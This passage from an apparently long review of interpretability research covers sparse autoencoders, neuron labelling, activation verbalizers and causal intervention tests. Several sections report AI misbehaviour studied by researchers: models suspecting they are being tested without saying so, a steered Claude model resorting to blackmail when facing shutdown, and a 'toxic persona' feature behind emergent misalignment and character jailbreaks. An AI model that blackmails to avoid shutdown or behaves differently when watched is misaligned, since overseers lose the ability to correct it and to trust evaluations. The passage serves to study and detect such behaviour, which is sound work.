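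The trained models differed from the random ones in how abstract their features were. Heap and colleagues measured whether each feature's activity was concentrated on one token or spread over many. Activity became more spread out in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect of categories that depend on meaning, while features in the random models stayed close to single words. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that their result does not mean SAEs find nothing in trained models. However, an average score over many features can't show that SAEs have found something.

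Korznikov and colleagues made the dictionary random instead of the model. They fixed the feature directions at random values in one version, let each direction move only a little from its random start in another, and fixed the encoder in a third. These dictionaries scored 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, on how well explanations fitted their features. The scores were 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of whether single features matched known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model.

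The comparison is a little less damning than it looks, because in the second version training could turn a direction up to about 37° from its random start and so determine more than a third of its squared length. Even so, an explanation score of 0.90 is less impressive when a partly random dictionary gets 0.87. SAEs have also disappointed in practical comparisons. Chris Potts of Stanford mentions in a blog post, *Methodological disaster zone*, that they do worse than even simple baselines on a benchmark called AxBench.

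In terms of the conditions for label match, a high explanation score is evidence of coverage on ordinary text. It provides little evidence about rare cases or cases that another feature has absorbed, and none about whether the model uses the category. An SAE feature is best treated as a suggestion for a label, which can be valuable if nobody had thought of that label before.

### Are single neurons legible already?

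Researchers turned to SAEs because a network's individual neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. A neuron is a single unit in one of the small networks inside each layer, and many respond to things with no obvious connection. The standard example was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped to establish this view of neurons and now works at the AI company Goodfire, rejected it in a long essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay argues that researchers misread the evidence and that most neurons make sense as they are.

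The argument is like the Othello result in that what looks muddled under one label becomes orderly under another. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary, Cammarata now thinks the famous neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. Other neurons seem to have started with one meaning and broadened during training. One first detected the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. Cammarata calls this recursive generalization.

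According to the essay, the design of InceptionV1 is also to blame. Its last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. When Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had coarser categories, such as one neuron for cars in general, instead of the mixtures of unrelated things that the superposition hypothesis would suggest.

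According to the essay, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of language-model neurons in 2023, by its most generous measure. The newer estimates count "poles" instead of neurons, because a neuron's activation can be positive or negative and each sign may have its own job. In preliminary checks of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing, and advises against giving much weight to a single score.

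That second choice matters a great deal for labels. There is a sensible explanation for how a neuron came to respond to both "iy" and "do it yourself", but neither "iy" nor "home repairs" would be a good label for it. People are also good at finding connections after the fact, so to show that a connection is real, a researcher would have to predict a new input that should activate the neuron.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did make predictions in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's technical companion. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so its processing of any one token depends mostly on a small share of its neurons. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote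 descriptions of them. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions could also be used to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

It is hard to write such a passage from a vague label, so this is better evidence than most SAE scores. The 95% is less impressive because random text is easy to rule out. For a neuron described as responding to harmful requests, almost any random passage is a clear negative, and a description that mentioned only alarming words might do just as well. Near misses, such as the fish question, would be a harder test.

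Other researchers responded to the essay with both enthusiasm and doubt. According to the news summary, Potts called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply posted in late November, tested whether the result about weak activations holds for other models. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in error and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. With that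 many neurons involved, a person could have an accurate label for every one and still have no usable account of why the model chose a word. Tigges and colleagues also left out an expert that is always active in the model they tested. With that expert included, the model looks less sparse, keeping about 18% of its active neurons under their rule instead of 7.8%.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. Their results support part of Cammarata's case but add a complication. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B helps to produce the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but an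 automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. Labelling the neuron from the passages that activate it most, as researchers usually do, would have missed what the model uses it for.

Shone and Dunlap also tried using neurons to detect harmful text, which is close to what the "harmful request" label is for. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that neurons they chose by description generally did better than a keyword search, so the neurons detect more than alarming words. The neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer who already has good examples of harm would therefore probably still choose a trained classifier, while neurons may be more useful where nobody has collected examples yet.

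Of the conditions, persistence is the one this work has tested least. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both Goodfire pieces, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one reason for studying models' internals was to anticipate problems in situations unlike the training data. Researchers choose and score descriptions of neurons, like those of SAE features, on samples of existing text. A new kind of fraud can't be in those samples, so a description that fits them perfectly could still fail on it.

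## Translating activations into sentences

Probes and learned features require someone to supply a label. Another approach is to train a language model, here called the verbalizer, to take an activation as input and write about it. The model that produced the activation is called the target. A verbalizer might mention a category that nobody had thought to test for, but how far to trust its sentences depends on what its training rewarded.

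### Learning from questions with known answers

In 2024, Pan and colleagues trained a verbalizer to answer questions about activations, a task they called *LatentQA*. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), each training example consists of an activation, a question and an answer. The researchers instruct the target model to, for example, talk like a pirate, and record its activations. Another language model writes questions like "What is the assistant's tone?" and answers that follow from the instruction. The verbalizer learns to give the answer from the activations and the question.

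Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a film review is positive, and the task of predicting the words just before or after the recorded activations. They call these verbalizers activation oracles. To pass the oracle an activation v from the target, they add it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder in the prompt:

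h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling makes the added vector as long as h, so activations from different layers arrive at comparable strength.

These methods can train only on cases where somebody already knows the answer, usually because it follows from the text. Nobody can supply the correct answer to whether a refusal depended on harm or on alarming vocabulary, so an oracle has to generalise to that question from the cases it trained on. Training may also teach it to guess. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) that many LatentQA answers are hard to recover from the activations, so the data encourage vague or invented replies. The question can also strongly suggest an answer, as when an oracle is asked whether the target registered a request as harmful.

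*Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that an oracle could hardly predict which of two answers the target was about to give, scoring 0.55 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. Bauer and colleagues found that some poor results came from a bias towards answering "No". On a test for sycophancy, an oracle's answers were right only half the time, but the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" separated the cases fairly well, scoring 0.83 on the same kind of measure. Sampling repeatedly and checking for agreement also helps identify correct answers. When the target was hiding a secret word, 46.6% of an oracle's guesses were right, compared with 94.3% in the cases where at least eight of ten guesses agreed, though these made up only 19.4% of the total.

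### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduces a way to train a verbalizer without known correct answers. A second model, the reconstructor, has to recover the activation from the verbalizer's description alone. Both start as copies of the target model, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study.

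The verbalizer receives an activation h where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes a description z, four or five short passages long. The reconstructor takes z and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation. The goal of training is to reduce the reconstruction loss L, the average of the same squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖², as in a sparse autoencoder.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

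FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

Plain copies of the target did not work. The verbalizer had never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so it wrote nonsense. For a warm start, the researchers cut off passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize the features a language model would use there to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This usually brought the fraction of variance explained to about 0.3–0.4.

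Training then switched from the summaries to reinforcement learning. The verbalizer wrote its own descriptions, and each scored higher the closer the activation reconstructed from it was to the original, while the reconstructor learned to rebuild activations more accurately from these descriptions. A penalty discouraged the verbalizer from drifting far from how it wrote after the warm start. For three Claude models, the fraction rose to 0.6–0.8.

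### Why a false sentence can score well

The loss doesn't require the sentences to be true. If the verbalizer wrote "harmless" for every harmful request and "harmful" for every harmless one, and the reconstructor had learned to swap the words back, the reconstructions and the loss would be unchanged. The same holds for any rewriting of the descriptions that the reconstructor can undo. Only the warm start and the penalty favour ordinary meanings, and the warm start taught the verbalizer to imitate Claude's guesses about what a model might be using.

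Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, conclude that a sentence from which an activation can be reconstructed well identifies that activation but may not describe it. Similarly, a librarian can use a shelf mark to find a book without learning what the book is about.

This can happen in practice, at least in small models. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained verbalizers and reconstructors on simple texts made from templates, so that the true content of each activation was known. In all five standard runs, the pair developed what Dingeto calls private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor relied on. A separately trained reconstructor still relied on the true claims but made little use of the false wording.

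Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their own verbalizers by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Each change only slightly lowered the fraction of variance explained, and the drop did not grow during training. The verbalizers therefore encode little information in the exact wording or order of their descriptions. But this test would not detect the swap described above, because a paraphrase of "harmless request" still means a harmless request.

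### False details and reliable themes

A better check on the meaning of the sentences is to compare their claims about the input with the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a second language model to do this and found that a substantial share of the claims were false. That share stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved. Claims about the theme of a text were more reliable than claims about details. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records got the subject right but named a source the passage did not mention.

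True claims also tended to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used to judge whether any single claim was true.

Dingeto tested a published verbalizer for Qwen-2.5-7B by replacing its specific claims with false ones, one at a time. The reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. That is an underestimate, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time, but correcting for this would still leave the figure below 10%. Probes also had trouble recovering specific facts from these activations, so the verbalizer may have been adding details that were not there.

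Training can reward accuracy directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones during a short final stage of training, which made claims about the text considerably more accurate. In an earlier attempt, they penalised false claims throughout training, and the descriptions became vague. They also found that better reconstruction did not always make the descriptions more useful. After early gains, the descriptions became less informative about when a book was written and how the model under study solved mathematics problems, while the reconstruction score kept rising.

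"Harmful request" and "alarmingly worded request" share a theme but differ in detail, so a researcher can't use a verbalizer that is reliable only about themes to decide which label fits. These checks also test only claims about the input, not claims about what the model plans or believes.

### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one claim about a plan by editing the description that contained it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. They injected the difference between the two outputs at the line break,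 much as Lindsey had injected concepts.

When the injection was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The result links the description to the rhyme, but adding a direction for "mouse" might make a model write "mouse" whatever it had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even one. Editing the description so that even numbers were penalised increased odd answers more than adding a random vector did. The edit changed the description of the reward without specifying which number to write. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added vector may act like a new instruction in the prompt.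 The model could respond to it the same way whether the original state was a belief about rewards or only a record of the instructions. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Testing for an unspoken suspicion

Anthropic has used these verbalizers in audits before releasing models, partly to look for evaluation awareness that a model does not express. Nobody can check a description of an unspoken suspicion against the truth, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three changes that should make the model more or less suspicious, and tested whether the descriptions changed to match. For each transcript, they sampled 50 positions in Claude Opus 4.6's response. They counted the model as aware if a grading model found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 descriptions.

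Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports how often sentences translated from a model's activations indicated that it suspected a test. The rate was 26% on problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding, and below 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. In the destructive-actions test, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

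The researchers then changed the activations directly. They took the difference between the activations on a prompt announcing a test and those on a matched prompt, and added it to the model's activations or subtracted it. Adding the difference raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered measured awareness. Finally, they had Claude rewrite test questions to look more like real use. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise.

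The percentages are the share of transcripts in which at least one description mentions a suspected test, so they don't measure how strongly the model suspects one. If each description had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of transcripts would be wrongly counted as aware with 50 descriptions, and about 10% with 100. The method also misses cases. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it found less awareness than the model expressed in its own writing, and even descriptions of tokens next to a written suspicion did not mention that suspicion.

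These comparisons are good evidence that something in the activations differs between tests and ordinary use, and that the descriptions change with it. They are weaker evidence for the label "believes it is being tested". Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to the three changes in the same way. Rewriting the chemistry question removed its exam format as well as its resemblance to a test. The effect of the added vector is harder to explain by format, but the vector might represent the topic of testing rather than a belief about the present situation. Among 50 of Anthropic's internal coding sessions, the only two counted as showing test awareness were conversations about designing evaluations.

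Contrasting cases could narrow this down. A student might paste in a multiple-choice question from real homework, while an evaluator might write a test as a casual message. If the descriptions mentioned a test only in the student's case, "exam format" would be the better label. Even a clear result would be evidence only of which cases the category covers, not of whether the model uses it.

### Whose knowledge is in the description?

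A verbalizer could also produce a correct description without learning much from the target, by recovering the input text from the activations and then answering from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared verbalizers with an ordinary model that received only the text and a question about a fact, such as a country's currency. A LatentQA verbalizer built from Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64%, the same as the ordinary Llama model. With Ministral, the verbalizer scored 61% and the ordinary model 68%. High scores on these questions therefore don't show that a verbalizer has learned anything about the target beyond the text the target received.

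The researchers then taught the target model facts that the verbalizers did not know, about invented people with invented favourite foods, sports and home countries. The verbalizers got none of these facts right. In another version, the foods and countries were real but shuffled, so that they no longer matched what the people's names suggested. The verbalizers' answers fitted the original, stereotypical pairings better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned.

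Finally, Li and colleagues did the reverse and taught the verbalizer facts that the target did not know. The LatentQA verbalizer still got 12–45% right, depending on the type of fact. Each type had at most ten possible answers, so lucky guesses explain some of this, but probably not the highest scores.

Later work shows that some information does come from the target. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on their own version of the shuffled facts, giving the target only a person's name. Oracles for open models got about 14% right, compared with 5% without the training, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), three copies of a model had each learned to hint at a different secret word without saying it. They received identical text, but a verbalizer trained only on the original model produced three different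 answers, which recovering the text can't explain. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave a verbalizer the difference between such a copy's activations and the original model's, and recovered the secret word for most copies.

Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying a writer's native language, a blogger's age group or a book's period from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. Descriptions can therefore also add information that the model does not report well when asked. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model might not need the descriptions.

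None of this guarantees that a particular sentence came from the target rather than the verbalizer. A verbalizer built from the refusing model would share much of its knowledge about fraud. If the verbalizer described the bank letter as a harmful request, it might have recognised the fraud itself, even if the target had not. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that its experiments do not separate the two models' knowledge. The secret-word experiments suggest a better test, which is to keep the text fixed, change the target and attribute to the target only what changes in the description.

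### What a short description leaves out

Some researchers argue that translating an activation into words must lose information, however good the verbalizer is. *Bypass Observation* (2026) calls this "lossy verbalization", because a short text can include only some of what the activation holds. A rough count supports the argument. A 500-token description from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most 500 × log₂ 100,000, or about 8,300 bits, while an activation of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits. Many of those bits may be noise, so the count does not show that anything important is lost.

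The reconstruction loss trains descriptions to favour the information that accounts for the most variation in the activations, but a category can strongly affect behaviour while accounting for very little of that variation. If the difference between harmful and harmless requests made up 0.1% of the variation, leaving it out would lower the fraction explained from 0.700 to 0.699 at most. Researchers should therefore not conclude that the model hadn't represented harm just because a description doesn't mention it.

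*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) makes the stronger argument that some internal distinctions may have no equivalent human concept. A model could list the inputs that activate such a category and the effects of changing it without translating it into a human concept. Such a list might be enough for someone building a filter, provided it held for new inputs. It is possible that such categories exist, but failure to find a word for a category is weak evidence that it has no human equivalent. The Othello probes failed with "black" and "white" and succeeded once researchers tried "mine" and "yours".

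Current descriptions rarely include such effects. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders help to predict how changing a prompt will affect a model's behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

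A predicting model received the original conversation and a proposed change, and in some conditions could also consult one of the three tools. None of the tools improved its predictions overall. They sometimes revealed something useful, but at other times missed the relevant information or misled the model. Descriptions from natural language autoencoders almost always mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that mattered, but they explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where that part caused the behaviour.

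## Testing a label by changing the model's internals

A model can represent a distinction without acting on it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites an example from Konrad and colleagues, who studied a pretrained model's moral judgements. A linear classifier could easily detect moral framing from the activations, but the framing had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts.

More readings would not reveal this. Suppose the refusing model has a harm category and a vocabulary category, and only the vocabulary category affects refusals. Both are active on the bomb request and inactive on the bread request. A different request, such as the fish question, separates the two categories but also changes everything else in the text. To find out whether a refusal depends on the harm category, a researcher has to keep the request the same and change only that category. (Someone who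 could follow every weight could calculate the result without making the change, but nobody can do this for a large model.)

### Steering, patching and attribution graphs

Researchers make such changes in two main ways. In steering, they add a multiple of some direction to the activations or subtract it. Lindsey injected concepts by adding directions. Researchers can add a harm direction while the model processes the bread request to test whether the direction can cause a refusal, and subtract it while the model processes the bank letter to test whether the model needed it to refuse. Steering can push activations to values that no text would produce. Activation patching reduces this risk by recording an activation while the model processes one input and inserting it while the model processes another, so at least the model computed the inserted value itself.

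A successful intervention may not show which label is correct. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that editing a single direction out of a model's weights reduces its refusals. That direction might represent harm or refusing, and removing it would reduce refusals either way. Adding the direction when the model is asked "Could this request hurt anyone?" should change its answer if the direction represents harm, but would more probably make it decline the question if the direction represents refusing.

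Labels based on what activates a feature are a poor guide to what the feature does. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic, describe two features that were active on the word "green" and promoted green-related words. Both were active when Claude answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature concerned the numerical codes programmers use for colours. When Claude was asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

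Attribution graphs, like the one that Anthropic's researchers drew for 36 + 59, help to choose which features to change. In the simplest kind of graph, feature i contributes

z_i × w_ij

to feature j, where z_i is the activity of feature i and w_ij is the strength of the connection. A feature with activity 3 and a connection of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the later feature's input. The graph describes a simplified stand-in for the model, built from learned features, so researchers still have to test its connections on the model itself.

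Goel and colleagues tested whether connections of this kind help to predict which features matter. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the features in each group. A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and random ordering gives 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when it had only the passages that activated each feature most, and 0.355 when it also had the words that each feature promoted and its connections to later features. Ten groups are too few for a precise estimate, but the first score suggests that ranking features from activating passages alone is little better than guessing.

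The difference matters for labels about intent. Goel and colleagues found several features related to desperation and added each one while Claude Haiku 4.5 was in a fictional scenario where it faced shutdown and had material for blackmail. The model normally recognised the scenario as a test and refused to take part. Adding one of the features led it to blackmail, and adding the others had no effect. Judging by their connections, the feature that led to blackmail appeared to be involved in acting on desperation, and the others only in discussing it.

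### Inserting 4 + 5 into 1 + 2 + 3

Causal abstraction uses such tests to judge whole explanations. By this standard, an algorithm explains a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the general theory, which researchers have also applied to brains and weather patterns.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) uses the example of a network that adds three numbers. A person might add the first two and then add the third. To test whether the network does this, suppose that part of its activations, V, holds the sum of the first two numbers, S. Run the network on 4 + 5 + 6 and record V. Then run it on 1 + 2 + 3, but replace V with the recorded value. If the hypothesis is right, the network now has 9 where it had 3, and it should answer 9 + 3 = 12. In general, the test is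 whether

network(base, with V from source) = algorithm(base, with S from source)

for every pair of inputs. Researchers call the exchange an interchange intervention, and the share of pairs that pass is the interchange accuracy.

If the network answers 6, the exchange had no effect. V may play no part in the addition, the network may keep a second copy of the sum, or later parts may compensate for the change. An answer of 15 would suggest that V carries all three numbers or their total. An answer such as 7.4 fits none of these explanations. V may mix the sum with something else, or the later layers may not work properly on an unusual combination of activations.

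An answer of 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. Each number in 4 + 5 + 6 is three more than its counterpart in 1 + 2 + 3, so replacing any two of them gives 12. A better source is 5 + 9 + 4, which gives a different answer for every combination:

| Numbers that V carries | Answer with 4 + 5 + 6 as source | Answer with 5 + 9 + 4 as source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| First | 9 | 10 |
| Second | 9 | 13 |
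| Third | 9 | 7 |
| First and second | 12 | 17 |
| First and third | 12 | 11 |
| Second and third | 12 | 14 |
| All three | 15 | 18 |

Even an answer of 17 doesn't show that V holds a sum. V might hold 5 and 9 separately, with a later layer adding all three numbers at once. Exchanging the whole of V gives the same answer whether it holds the sum or the separate numbers, for every pair of inputs. To distinguish the two, a researcher would have to look for a smaller part of V that, when exchanged, changes only the first number.

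### A toxic persona

Some of the best evidence for a label about character comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI. They studied what changes inside GPT-4o when training on bad advice or insecure code makes it misbehave elsewhere. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the pretrained model, then measured each feature's activity on 44 test questions before and after the harmful fine-tuning. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity rose most.

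They then added each of these features to the original GPT-4o at a fixed strength. For the 40 that caused the most misalignment, they tried 15 strengths and chose the highest at which at most 10% of answers were incoherent. Without this limit, they might have counted incoherent answers as malicious. The ten strongest features made the original model misbehave, and subtracting them reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

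The most effective feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain. Wang and colleagues labelled it "toxic persona". They tested the label with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Some tell the model to play an unscrupulous character, and others use different tricks, such as presenting the request as historical research. The feature's peak activity was higher on a random character jailbreak than on a random harmless prompt 96% of the time. It was also higher on a random character jailbreak than on a random jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time. This supports "persona" over a broader label such as "forbidden request".

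Other comparisons make it less likely that the feature only responds to damage from fine-tuning. Among models trained on good or bad advice and code, the increase in the feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the well-behaved ones. The feature was not very active when brief training on ordinary human-written answers made GPT-4o slightly incoherent and occasionally offensive. Adding the feature to the original model improved its predictions of every set of bad advice but worsened its predictions of almost every set of good advice, so training on bad advice would tend to strengthen the feature.

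The evidence for a single category of "misalignment" is weaker. Adding the toxic persona increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, whereas adding a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. Six of the ten features concerned sarcasm or something similar. A model that gives reckless advice in imitation of satire is a different problem from one that imitates a villain, though counting bad answers might not distinguish them.

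Wang and colleagues used the same questions to choose the ten features and to measure their effects, so the effects probably look somewhat larger than they are. The researchers also already knew what misbehaviour to look for. But when they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature came 58th, so someone without that knowledge could have found it by reading through the top hundred. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data was malicious, even though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

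### Effects through an unused pathway

An intervention can produce the expected behaviour by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that copies a number x to its output. Its three internal values are h = (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The number reaches the output through h₃. The value h₁ varies with the input but does not affect the output. The value h₂ would affect the output, but it is always zero.

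Running the network on 1 gives h = (1, 0, 1). Suppose we then patch in the value from a run on 5 along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes h₁ and h₂. The two runs differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along v is (2, 2, 0). The patched values are therefore (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output as in the run on 5, although h₃, the only value that normally carries the number to the output, is still 1. The difference in h₁ has made h₂ nonzero, activating what Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway.

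Subtraction doesn't expose the mistake either. Removing the part of (5, 0, 5) that lies along v leaves (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output is zero. Someone who saw both results might conclude that v is necessary for carrying the number. Removing h₁ from the direction, since the output doesn't depend on h₁, would expose the mistake. Only h₂ would remain, and patching h₂ would do nothing because it is zero in both runs.

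Makelov and colleagues applied this check to GPT-2 Small, on the task of completing "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". They trained a direction in one layer to make the model choose the wrong name. Patching this direction reduced the right name's lead by 46.7%, but patching the layer's entire activation increased the lead by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later computation, the reduction fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction elsewhere in the model passed the check, as its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%, and they accept it as faithful to the model's own computation.

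Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that good explanations can meet this definition of an illusion. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues concede part of this for the tiny network, where a change of coordinates would make the illusory direction the ordinary one. In a language model, a similar change would have to mix activations from different components.

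Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing every learned direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place, because that patch involves no training. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole moves an answer by 1 and a learned part moves it by 3, the rest must push it back by 2. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained to change a film review's verdict from "great" to "terrible" moved the answer about three times as far as replacing the entire last activation did. When they trained directions to match the effect of changing the input, rather than to make the new answer as likely as possible, most of the excess disappeared in all fourteen models they tested.

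The comparison doesn't identify every mistaken direction. In Makelov's tiny network, v has the same effect as the whole, and the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept in GPT-2 has a larger effect than the whole (140.7% against 123.6%). But the comparison does help to distinguish what a model can be made to do from what it normally does. Tanyel and Ayvaz warn that an edit trained to remove a bad behaviour might work through a mechanism the model doesn't use for that behaviour, leaving the usual mechanism in place.

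Steering, the method behind the persona result, has no equivalent reference yet. The persona result is somewhat protected against directions like v, because Wang and colleagues took their directions from an autoencoder that had not been trained to change behaviour. But they then selected ten of 1,000 directions for their effects, which could also favour directions like v.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

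The tests can also pass too many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough to search exhaustively. It could compute XOR as "a or b, but not both", as "a without b, or b without a", or in other ways.

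They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right answers on their own. They found 85 perfect circuits, which had an average of 535.8 interpretations each in terms of logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched their variables. Both algorithms passed every interchange test, with a combined 159 perfect matches.

One reason is that a neuron's activity has no fixed division into 0 and 1. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are. If a researcher counts anything above 0.25 as "on", the neuron computes "or", but with a threshold of 0.75 it computes "and". Both readings fit its activity on all four inputs, and each can form part of a different account of the network.

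Larger networks made the problem worse. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which use the same weights for many tasks, but nobody has shown that training on many tasks reduces the number to one.

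Méloux and colleagues ask whether having several explanations matters, since physicists also use different formulations of mechanics that make the same predictions. Several explanations matter for a label when they predict different behaviour on new inputs or after a change to the model. XOR has only four inputs, so there are no new ones on which the explanations could disagree, as they could for a language model.

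### When the map does the work

In the addition example, V was part of the activations, but researchers usually have to search for a map that separates the algorithm's variable from everything else. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm for a task will match any network that performs the task.

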